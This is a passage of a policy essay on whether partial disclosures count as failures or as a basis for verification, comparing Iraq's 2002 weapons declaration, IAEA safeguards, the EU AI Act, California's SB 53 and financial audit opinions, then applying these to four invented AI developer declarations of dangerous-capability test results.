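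Powell was consistent, because he was answering two questions: whether Iraq had done its duty, and whether anyone could use what it had submitted. Either answer can be yes while the other is no. Iraq owed the Security Council a complete account and did not give one, but inspectors found plenty to work on in what it submitted. Conversely, an AI developer could publish every summary that California requires and still give an inspector almost nothing to test.

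People often confuse whether a partial disclosure can be a basis for verification with whether it is a failure. Those who want to start verifying can then sound as if they are excusing the gaps, and those who call the disclosure a failure can sound as if they want to discard it.

### The case for starting work

People who would treat a partial disclosure as a basis for verification can argue that:

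1. Partial information helps inspectors decide where to look.
2. Punishing partial disclosure makes developers and governments disclose less.
3. Inspectors can get the missing information later.

Iraq's declaration supports the claim that partial information helps. In the first three weeks of inspections, UNMOVIC visited 44 sites, eight of which Iraq had newly declared. The information Iraq repeated from earlier declarations was also useful. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, told the Security Council that the section on Iraq's old nuclear programme was substantively the same as the 1998 declaration and consistent with what the agency already knew. The IAEA's main open question was whether Iraq had restarted any nuclear work since 1998.

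A partial declaration can also send inspectors to the wrong places. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee warned in November 2002 that Iraq might flood inspectors with information about legitimate industries. The committee thought it less likely that Iraq would admit to "expendable" parts of its weapons programmes to look cooperative and divide the UN. Inspectors can protect themselves by treating the declaration as one of several sources of leads. Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC would also use defectors, purchasing records and overhead images to choose sites.

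Whether punishment discourages disclosure depends on what happens to a developer that says nothing. Suppose that a full declaration would cost a developer €3 million in tests and lost secrets, and a partial one €1 million. Silence costs nothing unless the regulator notices it, in which case the fine is €20 million. The regulator always notices the gaps in a partial declaration, and can either overlook them or impose a €3 million fine, which would bring the cost of a partial declaration to €4 million. (All the figures are invented.)

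| Chance that the regulator notices silence | Expected cost of silence | Cheapest choice if partial declarations go unpunished | Cheapest choice if they cost €3 million in fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €2 million | Partial declaration (€1 million) | Silence (€2 million) |
| 20% | €4 million | Partial declaration (€1 million) | Full declaration (€3 million) |

Punishing gaps in a disclosure backfires only if a developer loses less by staying silent than by declaring everything. This is usually true of voluntary disclosures. Nobody fines a developer for failing to publish a voluntary system card, so harsh criticism of incomplete cards gives it a reason to publish none. If the law requires a declaration by a certain date, the regulator can see at once if it is missing, and the argument against punishing gaps is much weaker.

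The example leaves out lying. A developer that expects a fine for writing "not tested" might invent a score instead. The penalty for a false entry therefore has to be high enough, given the chance of detection, that admitting the gap costs less.

The claim that inspectors can get the rest later sounds like a recommendation in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker, who later led the paper on six layers of assurance, suggests that states begin with an "initial, incomplete verification system" for AI and improve it when politics allows. But this recommendation is about the rules and the inspections, and does not mean that inspectors should accept declarations that break the rules.

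The IAEA's first nuclear safeguards, for example, covered only research and experimental reactors. A state that declared every reactor covered by the rules had made a complete declaration, even though the system itself was incomplete. If it had left one out, its declaration would also have been incomplete, and nothing in Baker's argument implies that inspectors should have accepted the omission.

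Baker's history shows that a limited start can lead to stronger verification. During the 1960s, states extended the IAEA's safeguards to all declared nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all had weaker predecessors, and that none of the strongest has had a known major failure.

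The same history shows how long a gap can last. The negotiators of comprehensive safeguards agreements apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret facilities and that most states could not build their own complete fuel cycle. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements. None of them built a weapon, but the IAEA's safeguards had not detected the facilities.

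The main fix, the Additional Protocol, required each state's agreement, and in 2025 at least 32 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still had no such protocol in force. The IAEA made changes faster when it could adopt them by majority vote. Baker therefore wants states to build in, from the start, the authority to close gaps.

The condition also applies to individual declarations. Inspectors are more likely to get the missing information if they have the power to demand it by a deadline and to withhold some benefit until it arrives. Without those powers, they can wait years. Under Assad, Syria resolved only seven of the OPCW's 26 outstanding issues in about a decade.

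### The case for calling it a failure

The opposing argument also has three parts:

1. The party had a duty to make a complete declaration.
2. If inspectors accept gaps, developers and governments learn to disclose selectively.
3. Inspectors waste time on large volumes of material.

A partial disclosure breaches a duty only if the rules required a complete one. The Security Council had demanded a complete declaration from Iraq, so Iraq's incomplete 12,000-page declaration breached that requirement, however useful it was. A developer that publishes a voluntary system card without a virology score may have broken no rule. If so, readers can still criticise the omission and refuse to rely on the card, but they cannot call the omission a breach of duty.

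Even where the duty to disclose is clear, someone has to know what is missing. On the day of Powell's press conference, the US State Department listed efforts to buy uranium from Niger among the omissions from Iraq's declaration. But the following March, the IAEA told the Security Council that the documents behind this claim were not authentic.

The worry about selective disclosure is well founded. In the table above, the developer chose a partial declaration whenever nobody punished it. Baker's history also supports the worry, because the gap in the IAEA's safeguards seems to have encouraged a few governments to run secret programmes.

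Inspectors can use the information in a partial disclosure without accepting its gaps. They could write to a developer, "We have begun testing the nine skills you documented. Your virology results are overdue." This would encourage the developer to disclose selectively only if it also received the full reward for a partial declaration, such as permission to release its model.

The IAEA does something similar when it keeps inspecting a state but withholds the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. Baker reports that for 2021 the agency was still looking into possible undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement in force, or 45%. The share was 47% for 2019 and 46% for 2025. These figures suggest that withholding the conclusion is not enough to close gaps quickly, though they do not show whether the same states remain on the list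 or whether the states are at fault for the delays.

The complaint about volume is partly about missing evidence. ElBaradei said more information from Iraq would make the inspectors' task "much shorter", even though he had just received seven volumes. He wanted documents and witnesses that could settle a question. Long passages without them take time to read and leave the question open.

Repetition takes up less of inspectors' time than it seems to, because they can compare reused text with the original, as Blix's staff did. Blix was fairly relaxed about the repetition, telling reporters that nobody could compile a 10,000-page report in a month without using a lot of old material. Volume hinders inspectors most when they have a fixed number of days, as most outside evaluators of AI models do.

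The three objections show that inspectors should record the failure, withhold the reward and limit the time they spend reading a partial disclosure, but not that they should ignore it. France's ambassador to the UN, Jean-David Levitte, took roughly this view of the doubts left by Iraq's declaration, saying that the Council had set up inspections precisely to deal with such uncertainties.

### Resolution 1441 and the word "and"

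In paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, the UN Security Council decided that "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with" the resolution and cooperate fully in implementing it would be a further material breach. The Council would then assess the matter.

Governments disagreed about whether the "and" meant both things had to happen. MEED, a business magazine about the Middle East, reported that some in the Bush administration thought a false or incomplete declaration was enough. Other Security Council members thought Iraq would also have to defy inspectors on the ground before facing the "serious consequences" the resolution threatened.

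The American legal argument appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002). John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, signed this memo on 7 December, the day Iraq delivered its declaration, which his office had not reviewed. He concluded that omissions alone were enough, for three main reasons:

- **Usage.** American courts have sometimes read "and" as "or" where the context required it.
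- **Absurd results.** If a breach required both failures, Iraq could declare everything truthfully, then turn inspectors away and not be in further breach. It could also let inspectors in everywhere but declare nothing.
- **The Council's intention.** A UN press release said that "any false statement or omission" would count as a further material breach.

The argument from absurd results is the best of these, but it depends on paragraph 4 describing the only way to commit a further breach. Turning inspectors away would have violated paragraph 5 of the same resolution, and the Council could have treated that as a separate breach. The press release is weaker evidence than the memo suggests. Yoo attributed the sentence to the Security Council, but it comes from a United Nations press summary of the meeting, and the Council voted on the resolution's text.

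Yoo's conclusion could also rest on paragraph 3, which required a complete declaration. On this reading, an incomplete declaration was itself a failure to comply with the resolution, so an omission would satisfy both halves of paragraph 4. But the Council would have had no need to mention omissions separately if they already counted as failures to comply.

The drafters probably did not intend to settle the point. The Iraq Inquiry found that the resolution was a compromise between the United States on one side and France and Russia on the other, and that it left "deliberate ambiguities" about how much non-compliance would be a material breach and who would decide.

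Britain leaned towards requiring both failures, as Foreign Secretary Jack Straw said on BBC radio, according to The Irish Times' *Iraq report not grounds for war says Straw*. In November, his department had advised against suggesting that an omission alone would be a breach. In December, it added that a breach could not be minor, and that much would depend on whether Iraq's conduct showed "deliberate non-co-operation rather than inefficiency or confusion".

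Prime Minister Tony Blair was less consistent with this advice. He told the Financial Times in December that Iraq would be in breach if it failed to cooperate, and gave a false declaration as one example. In November, he had agreed with President Bush's government on a more practical test, under which Iraq would be in material breach the first time inspectors found something significant that it had not declared. A government could not establish a breach under that test just by pointing to a gap in Iraq's declaration.

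Officials agreed more on what should happen next than on whether to call the declaration a "breach". Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, expected it to put Iraq in material breach but accepted that this would not justify war by itself. Straw called the declaration "a very serious failure to comply" but said it did not trigger military action. Inspections continued for another three months.

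The United States and Britain later avoided the dispute by alleging, in a draft resolution that CBS News published, that Iraq had both submitted false statements and omissions and failed to cooperate. The Council never adopted the resolution. In March 2003, Blair's office confirmed to the Attorney General that the Prime Minister believed Iraq was in breach on both grounds.

Britain's Ministry of Defence, which had to plan around this ambiguity, complained in November 2002 that many American officials could define a breach only by saying "we'll know when we see it". The drafters of an AI disclosure rule could avoid this problem by stating whether an omission alone counts as a breach, how serious it has to be, and who decides.

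### Penalties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act is clearer on these points. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documents or other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify what the Commission wants, explain why, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. A company that answers through its lawyers remains responsible for what they leave out.

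The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer even if the company has cooperated in every other way. But it must first find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also share its preliminary findings, give the company a hearing and keep the fine proportionate to the infringement. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

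These conditions answer some of the objections to punishing partial disclosure. The company knows what the Commission wants, so it cannot easily claim confusion, and an honest mistake made with reasonable care should not lead to a fine. But an answer is incomplete only in relation to the question, so if the Commission asks about cybersecurity but not virology, a complete answer could still leave out the most important result. The Commission can cover part of this gap by separately fining companies that break the Act's other rules, including those on the documentation they have to keep.

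In August 2026, the Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It asked about safety, security and how the companies trained their models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

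The AI Office prefers to start with informal dialogue. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Office may turn to its formal powers if "technical compliance dialogues" do not resolve its concerns. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case without a fine.

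In Europe, a partial disclosure is likely to lead first to a discussion with the Commission, and it becomes a punishable failure if the company does not properly answer a specific question by a deadline. That order is sensible, but the warning about incomplete answers comes with a formal request. A company that deals with the Commission informally may therefore face less pressure to answer fully, and the public cannot see what it said.

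California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, penalises a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, report a safety incident or follow its own safety framework. It also penalises "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the law's strictest duties, the maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's 3%.

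A statement can be misleading because of what it leaves out. If a developer wrote that its model had "passed our biology tests" without mentioning that it had failed the hardest one, the Attorney General could argue that the sentence was misleading even though it was true. A developer that merely says little is harder to punish. A court might eventually have to decide whether a very thin summary satisfies the duty to publish one.

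That gives a cautious company lawyer some reason to prefer short, vague summaries, since a detailed statement is easier to prove wrong. This would be unfortunate because the law's aim, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, is to produce more evidence about AI risks for future policy. The good-faith exception helps by protecting developers that give details and make honest mistakes, but requiring more detail would help more.

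### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors have long had to report on accounts that are partly right, partly wrong or impossible to check. They do not have to choose between "pass" and "fail". The usual standards give them four opinions:

- **Unqualified:** the accounts are fair in every respect that matters.
- **Qualified:** the accounts are fair except for a particular problem, which the auditor describes.
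- **Adverse:** the accounts as a whole are not fair.
- **Disclaimer:** the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion.

An auditor who finds a serious problem chooses among the last three based on the kind of problem and how widespread it is.

| | The problem affects a limited part of the accounts | The problem affects the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that something is wrong | Qualified | Adverse |
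| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

In an audit, leaving required information out of the accounts counts as a misstatement. A single omission can affect the accounts as a whole if the missing information is fundamental to understanding them. If the company itself blocks access to evidence, the auditor asks it to stop and may resign if it refuses.

The disclaimer is the most useful of these for AI. It corresponds to Zhao's "undecidable" verdict and roughly to what Blix told the Security Council, that he could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim to have no weapons. Powell said of those weapons, "We are convinced they do until they prove to us otherwise," but an auditor with only Blix's evidence would have had no basis for that opinion.

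The auditor's opinion is also separate from the penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if they come with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, but the Commission makes that decision, not the auditor. An AI inspector could similarly report what the evidence supports and let a regulator decide whether to impose fines or allow a model's release.

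The comparison with accounting is limited because accountants have detailed rules about what accounts must contain, while AI developers mostly choose their own tests for dangerous skills. An inspector cannot say that a declaration is "fair in every respect that matters" until someone has decided which respects those are.

Auditors also follow a rule that would work badly for inspectors. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on a company's accounts normally may not approve parts of them in the same report, because readers might take this as approval of the whole. The rule makes sense for investors deciding whether to trust a company, but an inspector who has confirmed nine of a model's ten test results should be able to say so. Giving the overall opinion before the individual results would reduce the risk that the developer advertises only the favorable ones.

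### Four invented declarations

Suppose a regulator requires developers to report on ten dangerous skills. For each skill, they must name the exact model version tested, give the score, describe the elicitation and attach the logs. Four developers respond.

| Model | What the developer submits | Has it met its duty? | Opinion on the whole declaration | What the inspector can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
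| Wren | Two pages, with logs for four skills and "not tested" for six | No | Adverse | Four sets of logs and a list of six skills to test |
| Plover 4 | The declaration for Plover 3 with the name changed | No | Disclaimer at first | Old scores to compare with new ones |
| Curlew | Full results for nine skills and a blank for virology | No | Adverse | Nine sets of results and one obvious question |
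| Bittern | 900 pages of claims about all ten skills, without logs | No | Disclaimer | Specific claims to test |

All four developers have failed in their duty, and all four have given the inspector something to work with.

**Wren** comes from a small company that ran a few short tests and said so. Its declaration gets an adverse opinion because more than half of the required information is missing, even though it is the most candid of the four. The opinion does not accuse the developer of dishonesty. The inspector can check the four sets of logs on the first day and spend the rest of the time on the six untested skills. Because the developer admitted that it did little elicitation, the inspector also knows not to take the four low scores as evidence that Wren is harmless.

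Plover 4 is harder to judge because the inspector does not yet know where the scores came from, as with Heron 3's copied virology section. The inspector should give a disclaimer until the developer supplies the test dates and the versions tested. If the scores turn out to be Plover 3's, the declaration makes false claims about all ten of Plover 4's skills, and the opinion should become adverse. The developer could avoid much of this by volunteering a correction.

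The inspector can still use the old declaration by running the same ten tests on Plover 4 to see where it has improved. If one skill has improved a lot, the old safeguards might no longer be enough in that area.

Curlew completed nine of the ten sections. If the regulator mainly wants to know whether the model could help someone start a pandemic, the missing section is fundamental, and the opinion should be adverse even though the other nine are excellent. Counting completed sections would give Curlew 90% and suggest a qualified opinion, which would be right if the blank had been for a minor skill.

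The developer might say that it has the virology results but considers them too dangerous to submit. The inspector should then offer to have an independent laboratory read them in confidence. If the laboratory confirms that the results are complete and reports what they imply, the inspector may be able to give an unqualified opinion. If the developer refuses the offer, suspicion is reasonable. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, refusing a safe offer raised the probability of concealment to 86%. The inspector should test Curlew's virology skills whether or not the developer accepts.

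**Bittern**'s declaration looks the most complete, and an official who checked only the headings might pass it. But reading it could take up much of the inspector's time. At ten pages an hour, its 900 pages take 90 hours. One inspector with 20 business days, or about 160 hours, would have 70 hours left to test the model.

It would be better for the inspector to ask the developer to produce, within a week, the logs behind the virology claim and ten others picked at random. If the developer had logs for 90% of its claims, the chance of it producing two or fewer of the random ten would be less than one in a million. A developer that produces only two is therefore missing far more than a few logs. If it produces all ten, the declaration may be much better than it looked, and the inspector can ask for the rest.

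If the regulator could impose European-style fines, its clearest case would be against Bittern's developer, but only once that developer had missed the deadline for the logs. The next clearest would be against Curlew's developer, if it refused the confidential review. Plover's developer might have been careless or dishonest, and the fine should depend on which. Wren's developer was arguably negligent in not testing six skills, but the regulator would probably learn more by giving it three months to finish than by fining it. If it were fined as heavily as Bittern's developer, it would have good reason to send 900 pages next time.
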